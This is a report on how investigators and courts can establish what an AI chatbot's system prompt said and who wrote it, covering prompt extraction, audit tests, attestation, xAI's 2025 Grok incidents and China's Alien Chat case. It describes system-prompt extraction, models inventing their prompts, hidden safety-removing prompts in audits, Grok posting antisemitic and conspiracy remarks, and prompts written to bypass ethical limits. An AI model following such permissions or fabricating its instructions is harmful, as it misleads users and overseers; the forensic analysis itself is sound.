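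Exact wording was also rare. Of the 41 models, only Grok recited the text of its prompt. Twelve gave detailed rules in their own words, and the other 28 gave little more than a name and some general commitments to being helpful and harmless. Zheng and colleagues count all 41 as successes because each model gave similar answers to different approaches. This seems generous, because a model with no system prompt can also give a consistent account of its "instructions", based on what it learned in training. The researchers reached the models through a service that resells access to many companies' models, and more than half were open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such models often run without any system prompt unless the customer writes one.

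### Why a model may invent a prompt, and how to check

A model generates a recited prompt like any other text, and its training data probably include many published and leaked prompts that it can imitate, so what it recites can be consistent across attempts and still false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never gave the right one however the agent asked. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on text written by other companies' models. In their tests with known prompts, agreement between attempts correlated closely with accuracy (0.94), but they acknowledge that they could measure only agreement for a model whose real prompt is secret.

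Repeating the extraction is still worthwhile, preferably with different people using different methods in fresh conversations. When OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried a few approaches, got the same text each time and concluded that he probably had the real prompt.

Several weaker clues together can also suggest that a text is genuine. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found that GPT-5 could give the current date through OpenAI's API, the connection that outside programmers use. It could do so even after he supplied his own system prompt, so something else was reaching the model. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a text that set the model's "oververbosity" to 3. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but he found that a similar prompt with the same odd word had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked the model about its oververbosity,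 it gave a setting of about 3 out of 10. The matching number is better evidence than the matching word, because his question had supplied the word.

Agreement between extracted copies counts for less if the chatbot can search the web. In July 2025 a user appeared to have extracted the prompt of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. Willison pointed out that the chatbot might instead have found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4 online. In that case, several people could extract identical text that belonged to a different product.

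An investigator can compare an extracted system prompt with whatever the company has published. If the published parts match, the rest is more likely to be genuine, although the model may be repeating published text it saw in training. The strongest check is to have the company confirm the text, but a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to confirm a damaging leak.

### Real prompts that are incomplete or out of date

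Developers can avoid the problem of invented text by publishing their prompts, but few do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI regularly published their chatbots' system prompts. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu release their models' weights, which lets anyone who hosts a model write a new prompt for it, but they did not disclose the prompts of their own services.

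Companies may publish only part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers its apps but not its API. For current models it gives one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Willison (2025) reported in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that when Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it left out the descriptions of the models' tools, which outsiders knew only from a leak. The missing material can be long. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, counted 16,739 words in one extracted Claude prompt. In a later post, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison gives a list of 23 tools that he got by asking the model.

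Tool descriptions can matter in a lawsuit because they can contain instructions about behaviour, such as when to search a user's earlier chats. If Coach Rex had such a tool, its description could determine whether the chatbot found an earlier chat in which the dizzy member mentioned fainting.

Many prompts are also assembled from templates. xAI's published files are written for Jinja, a program that fills in blanks and can include or drop passages depending on conditions, just before the text goes to the model. The gym's template might include the line about doctors only for members who had switched off health tips. An investigator would then need both the template and the settings of the member who fainted, as they were that evening, to tell whether the line was in force for her. Companies may also test two versions of a prompt on different users at the same time.

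Even a dated public log of system prompts can miss whole versions. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that did not appear in its published prompt history. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating its repository inadequate and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically.

### Making a company produce the prompt

The surest way to get the original text is to compel the company to produce it. In civil discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material, a plaintiff can ask for every version of a prompt over a given period, with the edit history, comments and test results. The company may object that the request is excessive or covers trade secrets. Judges commonly protect trade secrets by limiting who may see the documents, so the public may never learn what the prompt was.

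State attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they file a case, but a company has to produce only what the subpoena covers. Florida's subpoena doesn't list system prompts, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to produce them unless they count as policies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Among other things, it asked how they develop and approve characters and how they test for harm before and after release. An answer about characters could well include persona instructions and the names of the people who approved them. The FTC generally keeps individual answers confidential, but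 it can publish overall findings and can open an investigation if the answers reveal a possible violation.

None of these powers can recover a prompt that nobody saved. A company has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it may have overwritten the prompt before then. If it loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

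### What a court asks of the document

Whoever offers a document in federal court must authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim it is. This standard is easy to meet, and the jury can still decide that the document is a fake. A lawyer could meet it with testimony from an engineer who worked on the prompt, or by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. A company that handed over a prompt from its own files will rarely succeed in denying that the prompt is genuine.

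The evidence a lawyer needs for a leaked prompt depends on what the lawyer claims it is. If the claim is only that the chatbot recited this text to a user on 3 March, the user can testify to that and bring a screenshot. If the claim is that the text was the gym's system prompt that day, the lawyer also needs evidence that the recital was accurate, such as repeated extractions of the same text or a published copy that matches.

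Extracted copies must also satisfy the rule on originals. To prove the content of a written document, a party normally needs the original or a reliable duplicate. It may use other evidence if the original is lost, unless it lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. It may also use other evidence if its opponent has the original, was notified that the content would be at issue, and fails to produce it. If a gym refused to produce the Coach Rex prompt, jurors could therefore see a member's screenshot instead.

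The hearsay rule is less of a problem. It generally excludes statements made outside court if a party offers them to prove that they are true. "Do not suggest seeing a doctor" is a command, so it can't be true or false. A comment such as "members cancel when Rex takes dizziness seriously" does make a factual claim, but the rule doesn't cover a party's own statements when an opponent uses them against that party. In federal court these include employees' statements about matters within the scope of their jobs. California's version is narrower and generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. To introduce a reassuring comment in its own defence, the gym would need a different exception, such as the one for routine business records.

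Under the rule of completeness, if the member's lawyer shows jurors only the line about doctors, the gym can insist that they also see any other part that they should in fairness consider with it. A tool description with an instruction for Coach Rex to display an emergency number whenever someone mentioned fainting would probably qualify.

### Records that a company could keep

A company could save the exact text it sent to the model for each reply, along with the time and the model version, so that it could later prove what its prompt was. These records would show which parts of a template were active for a particular user. But they would take up storage and contain users' personal information, and outsiders would have to trust the company not to alter them.

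A tamper-evident log would reduce the need to trust a company's own record of its prompts. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes one for the files that connect models to outside tools, and the same design would work for prompts. The log combines each new entry with a hash of everything before it, so editing, deleting or reordering old entries changes the final hash, known as the root. The hashes form a tree, so checking that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. The design works only if people outside the company keep copies of earlier roots, since the company could otherwise rebuild the whole log without detection. The log also can't reveal a prompt that nobody entered.

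A company that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish a cryptographic commitment, one of the tools covered in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). The published string reveals nothing about the prompt, but the company can't later pass off a different text as the one it committed to. If the gym had published a commitment every day, a regulator could have it reveal the text behind the one from the day of the accident. This would prove that the text existed that day, but not that the chatbot was using it.

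### Testing which prompt a chatbot is using

Outsiders can test a live chatbot by comparing its replies with those of a reference copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem, in which the question is whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version that needs only one reply to each question from the service under test:

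1. Send a question once to the service and 100 times to the reference copy.
2. Score every reply by how unexpected its words are to the reference model.
3. Calculate where the service's reply ranks among the 100 others, as a fraction *r*.
4. Repeat with 100 different questions and check whether the values of *r* are evenly spread between 0 and 1.

The formula for the third step is:

*r* = (number of reference scores below the service's score + *U* × number of ties) / 100

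Here *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's reply scores higher than 80 of the reference replies and ties with none, *r* is 0.8. When the service and the reference copy are the same, each tenth of the range should contain about ten of the 100 values. If 40 of them were above 0.9, the service would differ from the reference copy in some way.

Zhu and colleagues tried this by adding hidden prompts, designed to remove the safety rules, to two small open-weight models. They varied the share of replies that the hidden prompt affected from none to all, and the test detected the prompt in 86% to 90% of trials on average. It was much worse at detecting subtle changes. When they rounded the same models' weights to 8 bits to save memory, the test detected a change about 5% of the time, roughly its false-alarm rate.

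An auditor could check a published prompt by giving it to the reference copy and comparing the responses with those of the live service. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the test on ChatGPT or Claude. The test may also fail if the company knows how it works, a possibility Zhu and colleagues did not test.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that the prompts match. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used an earlier equality test on companies that resell access to well-known models, and cautioned that a pass applies only to the samples tested. The line about doctors would mostly affect replies to members who felt ill, so an auditor who asked Coach Rex a hundred questions about protein would probably miss it.

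Investigators can also compare a service with its own past, without a reference copy. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by measuring linguistic features of text collected at different times, and proposes community-run observatories to collect it. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, because even a tiny change can alter which token is more likely. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind. If someone had been sampling Coach Rex's output in the week of the accident, tests like these might contradict a claim that nothing had changed, but they would not show whether the gym had edited the prompt or the developer had updated the model.

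### Attestation

Attestation, the hardware-signed proof that Chan raised as a remedy, can establish exactly which software produced a reply. The software runs in a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't tamper with. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code. With each reply, the hardware signs a report containing that hash and a second hash, of the user's message and the reply. The user then verifies the signature with a key that the chipmaker or cloud company publishes, checks the first hash against the public code, and checks the second against the conversation.

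Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system to prove that an AI agent's replies had gone through a particular guardrail. They simulated 210 attacks by altering the guardrail's code, the signed report or the reply, and the checks caught all of them. Replies took 34% longer on average, and the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. Chan suggests a developer might accept such a cost only if it knows others are trying to do the same.

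Jin and colleagues stress that a valid proof doesn't mean the chatbot is safe. One of the guardrails they used caught only 54% of unsafe material, and a dishonest developer could look for ways around it. Their design also keeps the developer's system prompt private and leaves it out of the hash. To attest to a system prompt, the company would have to include it in the measured code and show the text to the public or an auditor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the evidence would still depend on the design of the hardware, an up-to-date record of the approved software and trust in the manufacturer.

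The agent in this experiment called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the proof covered the program that sent messages to the model but not the model itself. If the gym used the same arrangement, it could prove what its own software had sent, but not whether the model's developer had added a system message. To prove that, the model would also have to run on attested hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services that rent models to companies, offered this through its API.

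## Who wrote the instruction, and does it count as the company's?

Attestation can link a prompt to a reply, but it can't show who wrote the prompt. A company that can't deny a damaging prompt is genuine may still argue that an employee added it without permission, or that it went live by mistake. xAI made such arguments about Grok three times in 2025. Grok answers questions publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, when users tag it in a post, so outsiders saw the replies immediately but could check much less about who had caused them.

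### February: a line about Musk and Trump

In February 2025 a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots in which Grok's instructions told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Other users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, and its visible reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name either man. TechCrunch reproduced this once (*Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions*, 2025). By the morning of 23 February, Grok was naming Trump again.

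Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction that day. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

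Outsiders could check the behaviour and its reversal, and Babuschkin confirmed the substance of the text. But he was the only source for who wrote it, because xAI did not yet publish an edit history. His account is plausible. A few days earlier, Grok had said that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin had called that a "really terrible and bad failure", so an employee could easily have concluded that the company wanted fewer embarrassing answers about the two men.

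The company may also have shared that aim. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of them in tests in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. But an ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

### May: an "unauthorized modification"

On 14 May Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about the far-right conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. One user had asked only about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

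xAI then blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had bypassed the review process. The company promised further checks on employees' edits and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing its prompts.

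xAI's statement did not quote the offending text, and the only version in circulation came from Grok. It told Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, by a group that forecasts AI's effects, reproduces the text but cautions that Grok may have invented it. It also notes a suggestion that the command reached Grok through a separate tool. The wording fits the replies well, but Grok can search X, where people were already speculating about its instructions.

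The instruction's author is even less certain. xAI named nobody and did not explicitly say that an employee was responsible, although the checks it promised imply this. Grok blamed "some rogue employee", and when a journalist asked whether that was Musk, it replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". These replies are no better as evidence than Grok's version of the prompt.

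There is no public evidence that Musk was involved, but the joke points to an ambiguity in the word "unauthorized". A chief executive who skipped the review would have broken the company's procedure, but a court would very probably treat the change as the company's. Musk had amplified similar claims about South Africa, which gave outsiders a reason to suspect him but could equally have led an employee to expect his approval.

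### July: two separate texts

On Sunday 6 July xAI added the line about well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims to its published prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. On Tuesday Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, called itself MechaHitler and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". NPR's report linked the posts to the new line, which xAI removed that Tuesday.

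xAI later blamed a different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated an "upstream code path", apparently software that helps assemble Grok's input before the model receives it. The update added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that the company had withdrawn from use. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok's replies off at 3:13 the next afternoon, according to the copy of the statement on the website *Groks instructies*.

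xAI said it had run ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and had traced the behaviour to three of the deprecated lines:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

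The published line and the deprecated one about "politically correct" people bear on attribution differently. The published line was plainly xAI's, since it was in the company's own repository and suited Musk. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that in June he had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The version that xAI restored on 12 July also asked for "empirical evidence", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. But the published line covers only well-supported claims, so it is weak evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler. The deprecated lines are more closely connected to the posts, at least in xAI's account, but the company says it never meant to reactivate them.

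Outsiders could check part of that account. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published prompt history did not contain the line about offending people, but that history went back only to May and the line may have been older. Another line from the deprecated set, "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", appeared in the prompt that xAI published in May, which Newsday quoted at the time. So at least some of the set was xAI's own earlier text.

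Nobody outside the company could check the code update. The timing of Grok's replies is a partial test, since an antisemitic reply from before 11 pm on 7 July could not have come from the reactivated lines. xAI did not say whether its ablations had covered the published line, which was presumably in the prompt for much of the same 16 hours.

Chan describes the July incident as an unauthorised change, but xAI called it unintended. These are different excuses, because engineers who reactivate old text by mistake while updating the software are still doing their jobs.

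### When an employee's act counts as the company's

A company can act only through people, so the law needs rules for deciding which of their acts are the company's. In tort, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so an employee who breaks a company rule can still be acting within the scope of employment.

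California's courts ask whether the wrong arose from the job. In *Carr v. Wm. C. Crowell Co.* (1946), a carpenter threw a hammer at another worker in a dispute over the work, and the state's Supreme Court held the employer liable. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the same court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient while pretending to perform an ultrasound examination. The job gave him the opportunity, but his motives were purely personal.

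Babuschkin's account would put the February change well within the scope of employment, because the employee seems to have had access to the prompt through work and to have thought the change would help. Babuschkin offered this account to distance the company from the text, but if the line had injured someone, the account would have helped the plaintiff. The May change is harder to classify. Someone who used Grok to promote a personal political cause might have been on an independent course of conduct, but someone trying to please the boss probably was not.

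Federal criminal law uses a similar rule, but generally also requires that the employee meant to benefit the company at least in part. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier as part of an illegal boycott, although his managers had twice told him to stay out of it. The Model Penal Code protects companies more. For most serious crimes, it requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. Under that rule, a warning about dangerous users that reached only a junior reviewer at OpenAI would not be enough to convict the company, which is one reason an investigator would want organisation charts.

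### Whose state of mind counts

In California, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent authorised or ratified the conduct, knew in advance that the employee was unfit and kept the person on in conscious disregard of others' safety, or was personally guilty of malice, oppression or fraud. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the state's Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretionary authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. Supervising other people is not enough. The manager in that case qualified because she ran eight shops and made most of the important decisions about them.

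An engineer who types a line into a prompt will usually not be a managing agent. The person who decides how a chatbot should treat illness or politics for every user is much more likely to count as one, since that decision is arguably corporate policy. If a trainer at the gym wrote the Coach Rex line about doctors, the member would need evidence against someone more senior. Ratification requires actual knowledge of what the employee did, so an executive who learned that the line was endangering people and chose to keep it might have ratified it. xAI's quick reversals in February and May are evidence against ratification.

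Plaintiffs can also sue a company's leader personally. New Mexico has sued Musk, along with his companies, over sexual images of real children that the state says Grok made. The state alleges that staff warnings went unheeded, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

The question is harder when no single employee knew enough. Suppose an engineer at the gym knew that Coach Rex discouraged visits to the doctor, and a receptionist knew that members had been fainting after talking to it, but the two never spoke. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the gym knew both facts. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the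 sum of what all its employees knew, and an appeals court approved that instruction.

Other courts have resisted this idea. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected collective knowledge as a way to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper's files contained stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the knowledge themselves. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot's false statement would face the same difficulty if only another department knew the truth.

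The doctrine is easier to defend for facts than for intentions. We can reasonably expect a gym to combine what its engineer and receptionist know. But neither of them consciously disregarded a risk to members, and combining their knowledge doesn't mean that anyone did. If managers kept the two apart so that nobody would make the connection, wilful blindness would be a better theory.

### When weak change control is the fault

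A company's defence that a change to its system prompt was unauthorised is strongest if an outsider broke in, or if the claim requires a guilty state of mind among senior managers. The defence helps much less against a claim that an employee was careless at work, and it raises the question of why one person could change the instructions for every user. The company itself can be negligent for failing to prevent such changes, whether or not the employee acted within the scope of employment.

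Judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Say that having a second person approve each edit to Coach Rex costs the gym $20 in staff time. One unreviewed edit in 2,000 injures a member, at a cost of $200,000, so the average edit carries an expected loss of $100. If the reviewer would catch half of the dangerous edits, the review saves $50 for every $20 spent, and skipping it is careless. The figures are invented, but *P* is clearly higher for a company that has already had such an incident.

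After February, xAI knew that an employee could change how Grok treated a political subject without anyone's approval. Babuschkin nevertheless said that "the system is working as it should". His claim was fair about detection, because users noticed the line and the company removed it, but the system had failed to prevent the change. By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone got around it. A stronger control would have Grok's servers reject any prompt that a second person hadn't digitally signed, perhaps with an exception for emergency fixes that staff would review afterwards.

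Even that might not have prevented the July incident. xAI said it tested new models together with Grok's specialised prompt before release, but the deprecated lines arrived through a software update. To catch them, xAI would have had to check the complete text the model received after the update. The company said it had since added monitoring and pre-release procedures. Yet Chan found no measures against unauthorised prompt changes in xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025. A plaintiff could rely heavily on that omission, though a company may have controls that it leaves out of a public document.

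Chan proposes that developers designate an employee to be responsible for whether models adhere to their spec. This would also help with attribution, because it would be clear who should receive warnings. The employee would not automatically be a managing agent, because that status depends on the person's actual authority.

### When several parties wrote the instructions

xAI was both developer and deployer, but it still had users to blame. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This was partly right, since neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok into some of its worst posts. But if xAI's later statement is correct, its own instructions had told Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. The users supplied the hatred and xAI supplied the rule that made Grok imitate it. In tort, a third party's misuse generally does not excuse a company if the misuse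 was foreseeable, and abuse of a chatbot on X certainly was.

The same argument has returned in the lawsuits over Grok's image tools. The company blames "bad actors", while Virginia's attorney general says weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The company has also sued a user whom it accuses of getting around the safeguards, Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and its AI subsidiary is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. A sale or new name does not by itself cancel a company's liabilities, but a parent company isn't automatically liable for its subsidiary's debts.)

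With Coach Rex, the gym and the model's developer are separate companies. Courts might apply product liability law's rule for component suppliers to models. Under that rule, a supplier is liable if the component is itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and this made the product defective. The developer would not be responsible for the line about doctors merely because the model followed it. The developer might be responsible if the model routinely missed signs of a medical emergency, or if the developer's engineers had helped the gym write the prompt. The gym would be responsible for its own line, even if a hidden system message had made the result worse.

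The injured member does not have to prove that one party caused all the harm. Suppose she sues both companies for negligence in California, with $50,000 in medical bills and lost pay and $100,000 for pain and distress. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the gym, 30% to the developer and 10% to her, because she had told the chatbot never to let her make excuses. Her 10% reduces the amounts she can recover to $45,000 and $90,000. She can collect the whole $45,000 from either company, but for pain and distress the gym owes only $60,000 and the developer $30,000. A contract between the companies can shift the cost from one to the other without limiting what she can claim.

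Fault can be divided in this way, but states of mind generally cannot be pooled between companies. If the developer knew that its model followed medical instructions too literally and the gym knew that its members often fasted, the collective knowledge doctrine would not combine what they knew, because it covers only employees of one organisation. Chan suggests that deployers might publish their own specs, because they know more about their field than the developer does. A gym that had to write down how its chatbot should handle illness would find it harder to claim that it had never considered the question.

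### Records that would settle authorship

Different people may have written a line, approved it and put it into service. In July, the deprecated text and the update that revived it may well have had different authors. An investigator would therefore want several kinds of record.

| Record | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commit history, the log of saved edits | Which account changed which words, and when | Several people may share an account, and unsigned author names are easy to fake |
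| Review and approval records | Who read the change, who objected and who accepted it | Empty if someone bypassed review |
| Access and deployment logs | Who could edit the live prompt, when a text went live and which software assembled it | Companies often delete logs after a set period |
| Requests, chats and emails | Who asked for the change, and why | Spoken requests leave no trace |
| Test results | What staff had seen before release | Staff may not have tested the relevant case |
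| Job descriptions and disciplinary records | The author's authority, and how the company reacted | A company may discipline someone to protect itself |
| Contracts between developer and deployer | Who controlled each layer of instructions | The practice may differ from the contract |

xAI was updating its public repository by hand, so a commit there recorded who uploaded the text and when, which might not be who wrote it or when it went live. The dates of the "politically incorrect" line are also slightly uncertain. NPR reports that xAI added it on Sunday 6 July, while a programmer who spoke to Fortune (2025) dated the prompt change to Monday. NPR also dates its removal to 8 July, a day earlier than Neumann and colleagues do, perhaps because of time zones. xAI's internal deployment logs should contain the exact times.

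For the February incident, the internal commit history could confirm that a former OpenAI employee made the change, and the review records could confirm that nobody approved it. Neither could fully establish that Musk was not involved, because an executive can ask for a change out loud. To rule out a spoken request, an investigator would have to question the employee under oath.

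## Instructions that permit harmful content

xAI disowned the instructions that embarrassed it in 2025. The makers of Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app, couldn't do the same, because they had written its system prompt themselves. Their prompt gave the model written permission to produce the kind of material they went to prison over.

A permission like this is about the most damaging text an investigator can find. It is more damaging the closer the behavior it allows is to what the law forbids. The gym's line about doctors allows Coach Rex to stay silent, which leads to an injury only if a member is ill and trusts the chatbot. In the Alien Chat case, the output itself was illegal, so the violation didn't depend on any later event.

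### The Alien Chat case

Two developers, whom most press reports call by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, started building Alien Chat in May 2023 and released it a month later. They offered it to young people for company and emotional support. Members chatted with AI characters that ran on language models from abroad. A user reported the app, and in April 2024 police arrested both developers and the service shut down. By then Alien Chat had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026).

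In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to eighteen months. It found that they had written and modified system prompts to get past the model's ethical limits. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) quotes two phrases the court took as proof of intent: "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". Wang's own lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disclosed another line to a newspaper, under which "dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected" (South China Morning Post, *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). "Expected" is worse for the defence than "allowed" because it suggests Wang foresaw sexual replies as a normal part of the service.

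The court also had evidence from outside the prompt. Wang and Li ranked characters by popularity and rewarded the people who wrote them. Their review process covered the characters' backgrounds but not the conversations. Police examiners took 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users.

The sample is weak evidence that the developers built the app mainly for sex. The 150 users averaged 83 chats each, and a single obscene chat was enough to put a user among the 141, though users in that group averaged about 26. Nothing obscene appeared in 71% of the chats. One would expect roughly these results from a companion app that permitted sex and whose customers often wanted it, even if the developers had built it mainly for something else. The sample also left out the 92,000 users who had never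 paid.

### Who made the obscene text?

The authorities repeatedly changed their view of which crime this was. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026), a Beijing News report, traces the changes, using Wang as the example.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit, and illegal use of an information network |
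| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing obscene material for profit, and illegal use of an information network |
| Prosecutors file charges | Disseminating obscene material for profit |
| Trial court convicts | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Appeal court rules | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit |

Wang and Li wrote none of the obscene chats and presumably never saw most of them. The trial court acknowledged that one-to-one chats didn't spread in the way that "disseminating" suggests. To call the developers producers instead, it had to explain how they had made text that a model generated in reply to someone else's message. The court based much of its explanation on the system prompt, which therefore served both as evidence of what the developers had in mind and as the act by which they produced the material.

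The court also relied on China's interim rules on generative AI, which make providers responsible as producers of the content. Those rules took effect in August 2023, two months after the app's release and eight months before the arrests.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objects that the developers only supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. Yan questions punishing the helpers when nobody has charged the users. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer cited in ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, replies that the chats may look private but the model and platform are open to the public.

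### The defence that the changes made conversation livelier

Wang pleaded not guilty. Zhou said Wang had edited the prompt to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou also argued that the foreign models of the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway, that users had steered the conversations towards sex, and that private chats did little harm to society.

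The first motive is believable. Chatbots in 2023 often interrupted romantic scenes with lectures, and a developer tired of this might well have pasted in a sweeping permission without much thought. But a developer who permits explicit sex to make conversation livelier still intends to permit it.

If the foreign models would have produced pornography under any prompt, Wang's wording made less difference, which helps the defence. But if Wang already knew this in 2023, it also hurts the defence, because Wang gave the permission to a model while expecting the model to use it.

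Earlier drafts of the prompt and the developers' test chats would help settle the matter. Suppose Wang had first tried "be warm and don't lecture", got affectionate but non-sexual replies, and then added the line about explicit content. It would be hard to explain that change as an attempt to make the replies livelier. The innocent explanation would be much more plausible if Wang had added the line after users complained that characters became cold when users talked about a divorce.

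### The appeal

The Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned because it wanted expert help with the technology. Zhou asked for an experiment to check whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. The case resumed on 21 May, when an expert the court had chosen testified. Zhou said the testimony mainly addressed whether large models have obvious defects, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a report from Southern Metropolis Daily.

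On 3 December the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating, but left both sentences as they were. This was the final judgment, although Chinese law allows convicted people to petition for a retrial. Press reports that day gave no reasons for the ruling and didn't mention whether anyone had run the experiment. It is therefore unclear how far the appeal judges agreed with the trial court's reading of the prompt.

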